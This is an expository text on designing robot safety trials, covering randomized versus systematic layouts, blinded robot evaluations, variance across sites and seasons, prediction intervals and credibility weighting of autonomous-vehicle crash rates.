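William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published under the name "Student", agreed with Fisher about much of this but opposed random order in field trials, preferring a fixed, balanced pattern. One layout he favoured repeats the sequence A B B A across the field. If the soil improves steadily from left to right, A gets the worst and best strips of each group and B gets the two in between, so the gradient favours neither.

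Ziliak (2011), in *W.S. Gosset and Some Neglected Concepts in Experimental Statistics*, supports Gosset's case for balanced layouts. Gosset often had only two, four or seven observations of a new barley, and he wanted the smallest real error for the brewery's money. With so few observations, a random assignment can easily be lopsided. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two robot systems goes first in each of four blocks, the same system goes first every time in one trial out of eight. Ziliak reports that Gosset found balanced layouts more precise than random ones and better at detecting large, real differences. Fixed orders are also easier to follow, so field staff make fewer mistakes.

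Fisher mainly replied that a fixed order leaves the experimenter with no trustworthy measure of the error, even if the error is small. He also disputed that it would be small. Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, took the yields of 1,500 rows of a single wheat variety and labelled strips of them in the order A B B A. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the A strips yielded 1.745% more than the B strips. If the experimenters had chosen at random between A B B A and B A A B for each group of four, the standard error would have been 0.699%.

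The trial's estimate of its own error was also ambiguous. It was 0.659% if the analyst grouped the strips in fours and 0.897% if in pairs, and nothing in a fixed layout determines which to use. When Barbacki and Fisher split the field into six smaller trials, A came out ahead in all six. This is a serious failure, but it is one field, and a randomized trial will occasionally be that unlucky too. It shows that a regular order can coincide with a pattern in the ground, but not how often that happens.

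Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026) provide broader evidence in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*. They took 120 overlapping strips of 20 plots from the 1911 wheat yields and assigned five imaginary treatments to the plots in each strip. When treatments have no effect, a valid analysis at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time, and the randomized designs came close to that. The order ABCDE EDCBA, used twice in a row, gave too many false positives. The order ABCDE, used four times in a row, gave too few, so it would also tend to hide real differences. Results from fields in Germany, India and Burma were broadly similar.

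*Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated fields. Random allocation produced false positives at rates of 3.8% to 5.3%, while systematic allocation produced rates of 7.3% to 16.0% in every kind of field except one where the soil varied over short distances.

Errors in both directions are serious in safety testing. If the analysis produces too many false positives, a team may release a new version as an improvement when it is no safer than the old one. If it is too conservative, the team may fail to notice that a new version is less safe.

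But Speed has "little doubt" that Gosset was right to think the gain in precision outweighed the theoretical flaw. A fixed order can also suit a different purpose. *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials*, a 2022 simulation study, finds that a systematic layout is better for mapping how the best dose of a treatment varies across a field. A robot team mapping stopping distance along a slope might reasonably use a fixed order too.

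When the purpose is to test for a difference, a tester can get most of the balance and still randomize. When a colleague asked Fisher what he would do if he drew a Latin square at random and got a very regular one, Fisher said he thought he would draw again. Piepho and colleagues tried restricting the draw to layouts in which all treatments have the same average position. This leaves 993 possible layouts, and the false positive rate stayed close to 5%, although on the 1911 wheat data the method was no more precise than ordinary random blocks. In a robot trial with two systems and 40 blocks, the simplest version is to let system A go first in exactly 20 blocks, chosen at random. That still leaves about 138 billion possible orders to draw from.

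### Blind trials in robot laboratories

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues complain that robotics papers often report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. A team at the Toyota Research Institute used a much stricter protocol in a large study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They tested whether robot arms do better if their policy first learns from many tasks and then specialises in one.

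The team divided its physical runs into bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once from the same starting layout, in random order. Between runs, an operator put the objects back by matching the live camera view to an overlaid picture of the layout. The operator did not know which policy was running, which matters because the operator decided when to end each run and filled in the score sheet. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed about success in 2.31% of them.

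Each policy had 50 runs per task in each set of conditions, and the main comparisons used about 1,800 physical runs. When results were combined across tasks, the policies that had first learned from many tasks did better than those trained on one. The results for single tasks were less clear, with a statistically significant difference in only two of the three familiar tasks in ordinary conditions. Even 50 runs per policy, which is a lot of work for a laboratory, can be too few to show which policy is better at a single task.

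Several later studies use a similar protocol. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran every policy from one starting position, blind and in random order, before moving to the next position, so that changes in light, wear and the operator's attention would affect all policies about equally. *Mulligan* (2026) also gave the policies new anonymous labels at every starting position, which makes it harder for an operator to learn which label belongs to a good policy. It cites an earlier case in which a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of 8 runs from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory.

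*RoboArena* (2025) extends the idea to many laboratories. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server without learning which they are, chooses any scene and task, and tests both policies from closely matched starting conditions. The next pair can be tested in a completely different scene.

Blocks are easy to break by accident. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, another study from 2026, compared five policies in 28 blocks, with three runs per policy in each block, or 420 runs in all. The researchers averaged each set of three runs and applied an exact paired test to the blocks, much as in the worked example. But in 25 of the 28 blocks, two of the policies ran later than the others, on layouts that the team restored from photographs. The team could restore the positions of objects this way, but not the state of the laboratory during the earlier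 runs, so comparisons between the early and late policies have less protection against drift. The team also left out five further blocks because it could not reproduce their layouts reliably, but it did so before scoring them, which prevented the results from influencing the choice.

*Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots* (Mandve and Kant, 2026) provides an example closer to safety. A small wheeled robot drove towards a virtual line on a tiled floor and had to brake or turn before any part of it crossed. In a pilot of 300 runs, a spin that slowed down early and then drove away seemed better than a plain spin on the spot. But the team had tested the two manoeuvres on different days, and the approach speeds differed by about 4.3 cm/s, so nobody could tell whether the manoeuvre, the day or the speed had made the difference.

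The main experiment had 540 runs, covering five manoeuvres, three speeds, six distances for each manoeuvre and six repetitions. Mandve and Kant randomized the order within three blocks of 180 runs, and every combination appeared on both days. They excluded one run because of a tracking fault. The table gives the estimated distance at which each manoeuvre would succeed 90% of the time:

| Manoeuvre | 45 cm/s | 55 cm/s | 65 cm/s |
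|---|---|---|---|
| Straight braking | 3.8 cm | 5.0 cm | 7.6 cm |
| Plain spin | 5.9 cm | 7.9 cm | 10.7 cm |
| Spin with early slowing | 7.1 cm | 8.3 cm | 12.8 cm |

The general advantage seen in the pilot did not reappear. The plain spin needed less room at every speed, although the 95% intervals for the two spins overlap each time. At the two higher speeds, the robot's wheel readings matched its true motion more closely during the spin with early slowing.

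Each block of 180 runs took hours, which is too long for conditions to stay steady, and one block continued overnight. The random order therefore provided most of the protection against changing conditions. The trial used one robot on one floor over two days, so it is a good comparison of manoeuvres on that floor but limited evidence about other floors.

### Effects that blocking leaves in

Randomizing the order makes each system equally likely to go first, but it does not correct for one system changing the conditions for the next. Suppose version B digs ruts that raise the failure rate of whatever runs after it by 10 percentage points, while version A leaves the ground undisturbed. A runs after B in half the blocks, so A's average failure rate rises by 5 points while B's stays the same, and running more blocks will not reduce this bias.

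The best remedy is prevention, such as raking the ground, recharging the battery or letting the motors cool. The Latin square above also spreads this kind of effect evenly, because each system comes directly after each of the others exactly once. (To keep that property, the team can shuffle the days and the letters but not the times.)

If the team cannot prevent one system's run from affecting another's, it can analyse only the first run in each block, which no other system has affected. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a related procedure for getting independent data, keeping one randomly chosen policy's result from each round and discarding the rest. But with the correlation in the worked example, using only first runs would leave about 20 runs per version and make the variance of the difference about three and a half times as large.

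Some tests have carry-over by design. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) is a simulated benchmark in which industrial robots do successive jobs without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the previous ones left. Counting the jobs as separate observations would understate the uncertainty. The unit of analysis is therefore the whole run, and a block would have to contain one complete run of each system.

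Conditions can also change within a block for reasons unrelated to either system. If the change is gradual, the tester can add each run's position in the block to the analysis, as Fisher suggested. In his mangold data, this reduced the average standard error of a difference from 62.7 to 49.7. A sudden shower between two runs is harder to deal with. The tester may want to discard the block, but should set a rule for this before seeing any results. A tester who discards every block with a shower should limit the claim to steady weather.

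People's behavior is the hardest test condition to keep constant. A pedestrian who has just stepped aside for one robot may keep farther away from the next, and a child may come back to block its way. These reactions can depend on how the first robot behaved. If B drives aggressively, people may avoid A when it arrives ten minutes later, so A meets fewer obstacles and looks safer than it is. On a busy street, a tester can wait until the crowd has changed. In an office, where the same staff are present all day, it may be better to assign whole days to each system in random order. Conditions then differ more between the runs being compared, so $\rho$ falls and the team needs more days. Neither schedule measures how people will treat the robot after a month around it.

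Blocking lets evaluators compare systems, but it doesn't establish an absolute failure rate. Bose and Kuang regard the absolute rate as less informative because it depends to an unknown degree on conditions at the time of the test. The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Those rates don't predict how often the robots would fail in a kitchen.

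The same applies to the 30% and 50% in the worked example, unless the 40 hours were a fair sample of the robot's working hours. Those figures are also rates of task failure, not rates of harm. If each version caused a harmful event once in 10,000 runs, 80 runs would almost certainly contain none, and the trial would give no direct evidence about which version is less likely to hurt someone. Comparing a robot with human drivers is even harder because testers can rarely test both in the same block.

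Even a relative result may not carry over to other conditions, although Bose and Kuang describe such results as robust to reproduction. Speed makes a related criticism of Fisher's essay, that it concentrates on error within a single trial, which is often far smaller than the variation between years or places.

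## Spreading trials over sites and seasons

Suppose the 40 blocks in which version A of the delivery robot beat version B all took place at one site. Another 400 hours of trials there would measure A's lead at that site very precisely, but give no information about its lead in another town or in winter. A may have no lead in those conditions, because its cameras might work less well than B's lidar in a dim underpass or falling snow.

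The system-by-site interaction is how much the difference between two systems changes from site to site. The difference also changes from season to season, which is a separate interaction. Any conclusion about the whole target population has to allow for both.

### How the variances add up

Suppose a team tests every system at $m$ sites in $n$ seasons, with $r$ runs per system at each site in each season. Each site shifts a system's failure rate by an amount peculiar to that system, and the system's overall average includes the average of $m$ such shifts. Averaging $m$ independent amounts divides their variance by $m$, so the sites contribute $\sigma^2_{\text{site}}/m$. The seasons contribute $\sigma^2_{\text{season}}/n$ for the same reason. A site may also suit a system in one season only, like a ramp that ices over in January, and the trial averages $mn$ of these combinations. The luck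 of single runs averages out over all $mnr$ of them. The total for one system is

$$s = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{site}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{season}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{site}\times\text{season}}}{mn}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mnr}.$$

The first three variances all describe interactions with the system, because effects that are the same for every system cancel out of a comparison. Each system has its own shifts and its own chance variation, so the difference between two systems has variance $2s$ and standard error $\sqrt{2s}$. Statisticians call $s$ the semi-variance because it is half the variance of a difference.

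More runs at the same sites in the same seasons reduce only the last term. This is why Fisher held that the noise within each farm is the wrong measure of error for a conclusion about other farms. In a passage Piepho quotes, Fisher wrote that "the interaction with farms supplies the appropriate estimate of error". Precision then depends mainly on the number of farms, and much less on how carefully each trial is run.

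For a trial in one season, the team calculates the difference between the systems at each site and treats the $m$ differences as its data. The spread of these differences includes both chance variation between runs and the interaction. For trials over several seasons, Fisher added the variation between sites to the variation between seasons, then subtracted the variation among individual site-and-season combinations, which would otherwise be counted twice.

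Spreading trials over sites and seasons also makes the dispute over Gosset's fixed orders somewhat less important. The statistician Frank Yates pointed out in 1939 that a trial at many places can give a valid test of the overall difference even if the layout at each place is systematic, because the error is estimated from the variation between places and years. Piepho interprets this as assuming that the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels each time, so that the same system does not always go first.

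### Three ways to spend 1,000 runs

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 runs of each system. From earlier trials it puts the interaction variances at 0.004 for sites, 0.002 for seasons and 0.002 for their combination. The variance of a single run is 0.16, which is what a failure rate of 20% produces. The middle columns show what each source contributes to $s$:

| Plan | Sites | Seasons | Site × season | Single runs | Standard error of the difference |
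|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sites, 1 season, 200 runs at each | 0.00080 | 0.00200 | 0.00040 | 0.00016 | 0.082 |
| 20 sites, 1 season, 50 runs at each | 0.00020 | 0.00200 | 0.00010 | 0.00016 | 0.070 |
| 10 sites, 4 seasons, 25 runs at each per season | 0.00040 | 0.00050 | 0.00005 | 0.00016 | 0.047 |

The 95% intervals would extend roughly 16, 14 and 9 percentage points either side of the estimate. Quadrupling the number of sites helps little if the team tests in only one season, because the standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{2\times0.002}=0.063$ however many sites and runs the team adds. Ten times as many runs at the five sites would reduce the standard error only from 0.082 to 0.080.

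A team that tested in one season would not see this in its own data, because whatever was peculiar to that season affected the comparison at all 20 sites alike and so does not show up in the spread between them. From that spread, the team would calculate a standard error of about 0.030, less than half the true 0.070. With five sites, it would calculate 0.052 instead of 0.082. Adding sites therefore makes the trial more precise, but it also makes the team underestimate the standard error by more. Yan (2021) warns plant breeders of the same problem in *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding*. Heritability, their usual measure of reliability, is the share of the variation among varieties' averages that is genetic, and a value calculated from one year's trials is too high.

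Fisher's seasons were harvests, one a year. A robot team that tests in spring, summer, autumn and winter covers the regular differences between them, but in Fisher's sense it has sampled only one season. Sampling enough seasons can also take too long for a robot team, whose policy may change a dozen times in three years. For oats in Quebec, Yan estimates that breeders needed 3.2 years on average to reach a heritability of 0.75, with estimates from 1.2 to 6.3 depending on which years supplied the data.

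A team with only one season of trials can take the season variance from trials of earlier versions. The team with 20 sites and one season would add $2\times0.002$ to the variance it had calculated, which gives the correct figure of 0.070. This assumes that the seasons affect the new version about as much as they affected the old ones, which is doubtful if the team has just replaced the cameras.

Real trials often have too many repetitions at too few places. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* (Yan, 2021) examined five years of Canadian oat trials that compared 36 varieties a year. In Ontario, each variety had four plots at each of four or five locations. Four plots were about right for judging varieties at a single location. One plot per location was usually enough for a conclusion across all the locations, but three of the five years had too few locations.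 Yan defined "enough" as three quarters of the reliability that unlimited plots would give. This threshold is a convention, so the exact numbers matter less than the difference between the single-location and cross-location results. When Yan reanalysed the 2019 Ontario data using only two of the four plots, the main patterns remained.

Opening a new site costs more than another run at an old one, since someone has to get permission, ship the robot and map the building. Suppose opening a site costs as much as $c$ runs of each system. For a given budget in one season, the most precise plan has

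$$r=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{site}}+\sigma^2_{\text{site}\times\text{season}}}}$$

runs of each system per site. With the variances above and $c=25$, that is about 26 runs. Even with $c=100$ it is only 52, far fewer than the 200 in the five-site plan.

### The average site and the next site

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they pool trials of one treatment from several hospitals. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) distinguish two ways to pool them in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*. A fixed-effect analysis assumes the treatment has one true effect in all trials, so their results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis assumes each trial has its own true effect and estimates their average. Heterogeneity is the spread of these true effects. When the treatment is a new robot policy and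 the trials are sites, heterogeneity is the system-by-site interaction.

The choice between fixed-effect and random-effects pooling changes how much each site counts. If $s_i$ is the standard error of the result at site $i$ and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across sites, fixed-effect pooling weights the site by $1/s_i^2$ and random-effects pooling by $1/(s_i^2+\tau^2)$. Suppose a large site has a standard error of 1 percentage point, a small site has a standard error of 4, and $\tau$ is also 4. The large site then counts 16 times as much as the small one in fixed-effect pooling, but only 1.9 times as much in random-effects pooling, because even a perfect measurement there covers only one site.

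Suppose a team compares a new version of a robot with the old one at eight sites and measures the percentage of runs in which the robot passes within 30 cm of a pedestrian. The differences, new minus old, are −11, −8, −6, −4, −3, −2, 0 and +2 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 1.4. Their mean is −4, in favour of the new version, and their variance is 18. About 2 of that variance is due to chance ($1.4^2$) and the remaining 16 or so to real differences between sites, so $\tau$ is about 4. The standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{18/8}=1.5$.

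The 95% confidence interval for the average is $-4\pm2.36\times1.5$, or about −7.5 to −0.5. The new version has a lower rate of passing too close, on average, across sites like these.

The manager of a ninth site wants to know what will happen there, which calls for a prediction interval. The usual formula for $k$ sites, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives it, is

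$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated average and $t_{k-2}$ is a multiplier that allows for having few sites. Here it is 2.45, and the interval is $-4\pm2.45\sqrt{16+2.25}$, or about −14.5 to +6.5. The new version is safer on average by this measure and may still be less safe at the next site.

Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend also reporting the proportion of comparable settings in which a treatment is likely to help or harm. Under the same assumptions as the interval, the new version has about a 19% chance of doing worse at the ninth site. That is easier to act on than an interval 21 points wide. The manager might accept the new version if staff watch it closely for the first month.

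More runs would barely help the manager. Adding sites would keep narrowing the interval for the average without limit, but the interval for the next site can never be narrower than about 8 points either side, because sites differ by that much. With too few sites, the next-site interval is too wide to be useful, since the multiplier used to calculate it is 12.7 when there are only three.

The interval also depends on assumptions that robot trials can easily violate. It treats the true effects as normally distributed, which is wrong if the new version does slightly better at most sites and disastrously at a few. The multiplier is an ad hoc allowance for not knowing $\tau$ exactly. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* says the prediction applies to a new study "sufficiently similar" to those in the analysis, so an interval computed from eight hospitals doesn't apply to a railway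 station. The 95% coverage holds only on average over many analyses. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when that average is about right, because the interval from any one set of sites may have considerably lower coverage.

### Reversals and zones

At one of the eight sites, the old version did better by 2 points. That is 1.4 standard errors from zero, so it could be luck. Apparent reversals are common even when the true difference is the same at every site. If the new version were exactly 4 points better at all eight sites and each measured difference had a standard error of 3 points, at least one site would show the old version ahead 53% of the time.

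Other reversals have a cause. In the 2019 Ontario oat trials, Yan found that some varieties resistant to crown rust, a fungal disease, yielded well at four southern and eastern locations where the disease is common, but poorly at New Liskeard in the north, where it is rare. Similarly, a policy that makes a robot move slowly to avoid slipping on wet leaves might lead to fewer falls in a leafy park but more people bumping into the robot in a dry, crowded station.

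A reversal is useful to an operator only if it will happen again. Yan therefore separates repeatable interaction, which comes from lasting features such as soil and day length, from interaction that changes unpredictably every year. Breeders use the repeatable part by dividing the target population into zones and choosing a variety for each. They can handle the unpredictable part only by testing in more places and years.

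Yan sorted Quebec oat trials from 2013 to 2019 into two zones. The variety Akina had the highest yield in one zone, by a small margin, and Nicolas had the highest in the other zone and in the province as a whole. A grower in Akina's zone who followed the provincial average would therefore have chosen the second-best variety and lost only a little yield. Choosing the robot policy with the best average record could do much more harm if that policy were the more dangerous one on steep streets.

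Dividing the sites into zones leaves fewer sites in each zone. With the site variance of 0.004, 20 undivided sites contribute 0.0002 to $s$. If they are split into two zones of ten and 0.003 of the variance lies between the zones, the contribution within a zone falls to 0.0001. If only 0.0002 lies between them, the contribution rises to 0.00038, so the division nearly doubles that part of the error with little benefit. The contribution from single runs doubles in either case.

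The boundaries also have to be in the right place. Yan describes an analysis that divided Canadian barley trials into east and west and found no worthwhile zones. A later analysis of the same data found two clear zones, with the boundary between Saskatchewan and Manitoba, well west of the first. A team testing robots could make the same mistake if it divides its sites by city or sales region when the real division is between steep and flat streets. Searching the data for boundaries risks finding zones that aren't real, since some grouping of 20 sites will always look convincing. The Quebec zones are more credible because they rest on seven years of trials. A robot team could find its zones in one season's data and check them against the next season's.

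### Borrowing strength between zones

A zone with few runs need not rely on its own results alone. The team can combine them with results from elsewhere,

$$\text{estimate}=Z\times\text{own rate}+(1-Z)\times\text{overall rate},$$

where the weight $Z$ is close to 1 if the zone has plenty of data or if zones differ greatly, and close to 0 if it has little data and zones are much alike. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Insurers have long used it to set premiums and call $Z$ the credibility.

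Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the method to 648 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026:

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight $Z$ | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
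| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's estimate falls by 40%, which may suit an insurer but should worry a safety tester. At 6.12 crashes per million miles, about 45 crashes would be expected in Austin, but there were 74. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an excess if crashes occurred independently at a constant rate. Jang's weights are low because crash rates within each city also varied a lot between software versions and quarters. Austin's own rate is uncertain because Jang divided the total mileage using each city's share of all Waymo driving up to December 2025. If Austin's service was growing faster than the others, its true rate was lower. When a zone looks unusually dangerous, a tester should report that zone's own rate beside the combined one, because borrowing data from other zones can hide the problem the trial was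 meant to find.

Jang also forecast crash rates for cities with no data of their own. The model gives more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, so its forecast for Boston relies on data from San Francisco. The median for Boston is 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3. The interval for Miami is 0.05 to 11.3. The medians for all three new cities are hard to believe because they are less than half the lowest rate in the table. The forecasts appear to leave out the effect of software version, although the model estimates that the most common version has about six times the baseline crash rate.

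Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that let cities differ did far better than a single rate for all cities, but accounting for how similar the cities were brought no clear improvement. In simulations where similarity did matter, a test needed about 12 cities to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage over a cruder measure of similarity. Data on more crashes in the same four cities would not have settled whether similarity matters, for the same reason Fisher gave about farms.

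How much a team can learn about one zone from trials in another also affects where it should test. Piepho reports that an equal split of trials is best when all zones are equally correlated. Otherwise, two closely related zones need fewer trials each than a zone that resembles no other. In official maize trials in Germany and Poland, breeders usually enter a new variety in only one country. A study of these trials found that analysing both countries' results together made the estimates much more precise without extra plots. Testing every variety in both countries, with the same total number of plots, improved the estimates further.

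### Partial replication

The best of the German and Polish plans the study compared used partial replication, which puts every variety in every trial but repeats only some of them at each location. Piepho gives the example of 1,000 new lines at five locations. Each location grows 800 lines in one plot each and the other 200 in two plots each. The 200 are different at every location, so each line has six plots in all.

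A robot team with 20 candidate versions and five sites could do the same on a smaller scale. Each site would run all 20 versions once and repeat four, with a different four at each site. This takes 120 runs instead of the 200 needed for full duplication. The repeated runs show how much a version's results vary at one site. Without them, the team could still compare the versions, but it could not distinguish an interaction between version and site from chance, so it would not know whether to spend its next budget on more sites or more runs. With six runs per version, the team can identify poor candidates but cannot show that any version is safe.

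If no site has time for all 20 versions, the team can use what breeders call sparse testing and run each version at only some of the sites. It then has to plan which versions to test together at each site. If the weaker versions all go to the easy sites, their averages will make them look better than they are.

### RoboArena and RoboColosseum

Few robot researchers can visit dozens of sites themselves. *RoboArena*, whose blind paired protocol the previous section described, shares the work among seven universities that use the same model of robot arm. Their evaluators made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies, and after each pair they ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. These runs provided a reference ranking based on how far each policy got through the tasks.

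Rankings from the paired comparisons alone matched the reference better than those from a conventional test that gave each policy 44 runs on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference somewhat favors the paired comparisons, because it comes from the same scenes and even includes the same runs. Still, a test on a few fixed tasks was a poor guide to performance across many scenes, as the variance formula predicts if the interaction is large.

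The common way to turn paired results into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on $\theta_A-\theta_B$. It takes no account of the task, although a task that is too hard for both policies reveals little about either. The RoboArena team therefore sorted the comparisons into hidden types of task and used

$$\Pr(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_t \nu_t\; g(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\delta_t)\,\bigl[1-g(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\delta_t)\bigr].$$

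Here $\nu_t$ is the share of tasks of type $t$, $\delta_t$ is their difficulty, and $g$ converts any number into a probability. Each term is the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. The interaction $\psi$ measures how much better or worse a policy does on one type of task than expected from its general ability. This model matched the reference ranking more closely than Bradley–Terry did.

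RoboArena has since become a public leaderboard. By 17 July 2026, its data covered 3,883 sessions and 10,783 runs, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, had taken first place with 1,924 points, ahead of an Nvidia model with 1,881. If the points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the 43-point gap means Spirit v1.6 would win about 56% of comparisons with the Nvidia model.

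Spirit's lead was also uncertain because it had few comparisons. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post on robot benchmarks, some volunteer teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished, and the leaderboard now marks models with few results. If evaluators are more likely to give up when a particular policy is doing badly, the missing comparisons bias the results as well as widening the intervals.

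*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project that uses full-time operators instead of volunteers. The team reports 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They tested five robot policies and three general-purpose AI models on several kinds of robot. To see whether the ranking depended on the choice of sites, they repeatedly split the sites into random halves and ranked the systems separately in each.

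For two of the robots, about 85% of pairs of systems came out in the same order in both halves. For the SO-101, a cheap single arm, the figure was 59%, where chance would give 50%. Interaction between systems and sites could explain this low agreement, but so could chance, because each half has only half the data and systems of similar ability easily change places. Splitting the comparisons again at random, regardless of site, would help to separate the two explanations.

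Nguyen and colleagues also found that rankings from about 1,120 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs, and rankings from about 4,750 agreed on 95%. This is weaker evidence of stability, since 4,750 comparisons are most of the full set and a ranking based on them is bound to largely match the full one.

The project found that the better policy on one task could be much worse on another. In a separate test, each policy learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task and then made 25 attempts. On one robot, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 88% of the time. An average over tasks would be nearly useless to someone who needs only one of them done.

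RoboColosseum used many sites but ran for only 41 days, so the number of seasons, $n$ in the variance formula, is 1. This may matter little for a robot in a windowless factory but a great deal for one in a park. The scores also do not separate harm from ordinary failure, because operators stopped attempts that might have damaged the robot or nearby objects and scored them zero. They ended two series early for safety, one after a single attempt.

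### Sites chosen for convenience

All these calculations treat the sites as random draws from the target population, but sites are almost never chosen that way. Yan writes that the Ottawa oat programme chose its locations "for necessity or accessibility". Waymo picks the cities where it operates, and RoboArena's sites are universities that own the required robot.

Convenient sites tend to resemble one another. Suppose a new policy reduces a robot's failure rate by 5 points on flat, well-lit streets, which make up 70% of a delivery company's sites, and raises it by 6 points on the steep, dark streets that make up the rest. The average change over all sites is $0.7\times(-5)+0.3\times6=-1.7$ points. A team that tests only on flat streets near its offices will find an improvement of 5 points, with little variation between sites. Testing more flat sites will narrow the interval around this wrong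 estimate. The prediction interval will also be too narrow, because $\tau$ is estimated from the same sites.

The remedy is to list the places where the robot might work, divide them into zones, and draw sites at random within each. The team can run extra trials on steep streets if it then weights the results by how much of the robot's work takes place there. Owners will refuse access to some sites, and the team should publish how many were refused and what kind of places they were, since owners of crowded or awkward buildings may be the most likely to refuse.

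Even if most sites can't be chosen at random, a few random ones are a useful check. A team with 15 convenient sites could pick five more at random and see whether their results fall within the prediction interval from the first 15. Five sites would probably reveal a large mismatch but could easily miss a moderate one. In the example above, all five would be flat 17% of the time.

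## Recording conditions and adjusting for them

A record of the test conditions can help the tester find out why a robot does worse at one site than at another. It can also help the tester compare two systems more fairly when they ran in different weather. Statisticians call a measurement used this way, such as rain rate or light level, a covariate.

### What to measure on each run

In the Quebec forest, Boxan and colleagues logged the weather every minute from a station on the site, along with the snow depth and the vehicle's power consumption. A team testing a delivery robot might keep records like these:

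| Condition | What to record | Why a simple label is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Lux, camera settings and brightness of the first image | "Evening" covers both a lit street and a dark path |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour, every minute | An hourly average hides a two-minute downpour |
| Wind | Gust speed near the robot's height | A rooftop station misses the shelter of buildings |
| Surface | Photographs, temperature and grip on a short test stretch | "Snow" can be dry powder or wet slush |
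| Battery | Charge and voltage at the start | The charge at the end depends on how the robot drove |
| People | Number near the route before the robot arrives | People move when they see the robot |

*Physical AI* also recommends recording the hardware and software configuration, every human intervention and a verified outcome. These records help the team choose the right remedy. For example, a loose camera mount needs repair, but a robot that repeatedly fails on an object its camera sees correctly may need more training.

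An accurate light reading can be a poor guide to what a robot's cameras record. In Cowling's robot-arm experiment, the light in the workspace fell from 519 to 45 lux, but the average brightness of the images fell by only 3% for the front camera and by 19% for the wrist camera. Both cameras were on automatic exposure, which most likely compensated for the dimmer light. The similar success rates in the two conditions are therefore not evidence that the policies can cope with dark images. The normal-light images also had 47% more saturated colours than the training images, even though both sets were recorded at about the same light level.

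*Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) fixed the exposure, gain and white balance of both cameras in its lighting tests, so the cameras did not compensate for the change in light before it reached the policy. This is the right way to test whether a policy can handle darker images. But if the robot will use automatic exposure in service, a safety test should leave it on and record the settings. Cowling warns that camera settings can reset without notice when someone reconnects a camera.

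### Declared and realized conditions

The declared condition of a run is what the tester intended, such as "lights off", and the realized condition is what actually held. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) gives several examples of mismatches between the two, from a laboratory with a four-legged robot and small drones. In one, an emergency stop was still active from earlier, and the system recorded 48 seconds of a drone sitting on the ground. In another, a flight program finished without an error although nothing had flown.

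RoboFACTS is software that rejects any experiment plan that varies a factor without recording it. The researcher first declares the factors (such as the lighting or the number of drones), the levels each can take, and the fields that every record must contain.

Before each run, a set of checks called the gate covers things like the battery and whether the motion-capture cameras can see every robot. An operator confirms whatever a script cannot check, and the software stores the answers with the run. After the run, more checks cover the recording, including whether the drone left the ground. A run that fails a check is labelled "excluded", one with an incomplete record is "unverified", and the rest are "usable".

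A coverage index counts the usable runs for each combination of conditions, so the team can see what it still has to test. One combination had 14 runs, but the software had excluded 11 of them, so the index counted three. The index also lists the levels of each factor $f$ for which the only evidence comes from simulation:

$$H_f=\{\ell : n_f^{\text{sim}}(\ell)>0,\; n_f^{\text{hw}}(\ell)=0\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a level, such as "dark", and the two $n$'s are the numbers of usable simulation runs and usable hardware runs in which a check confirmed that level.

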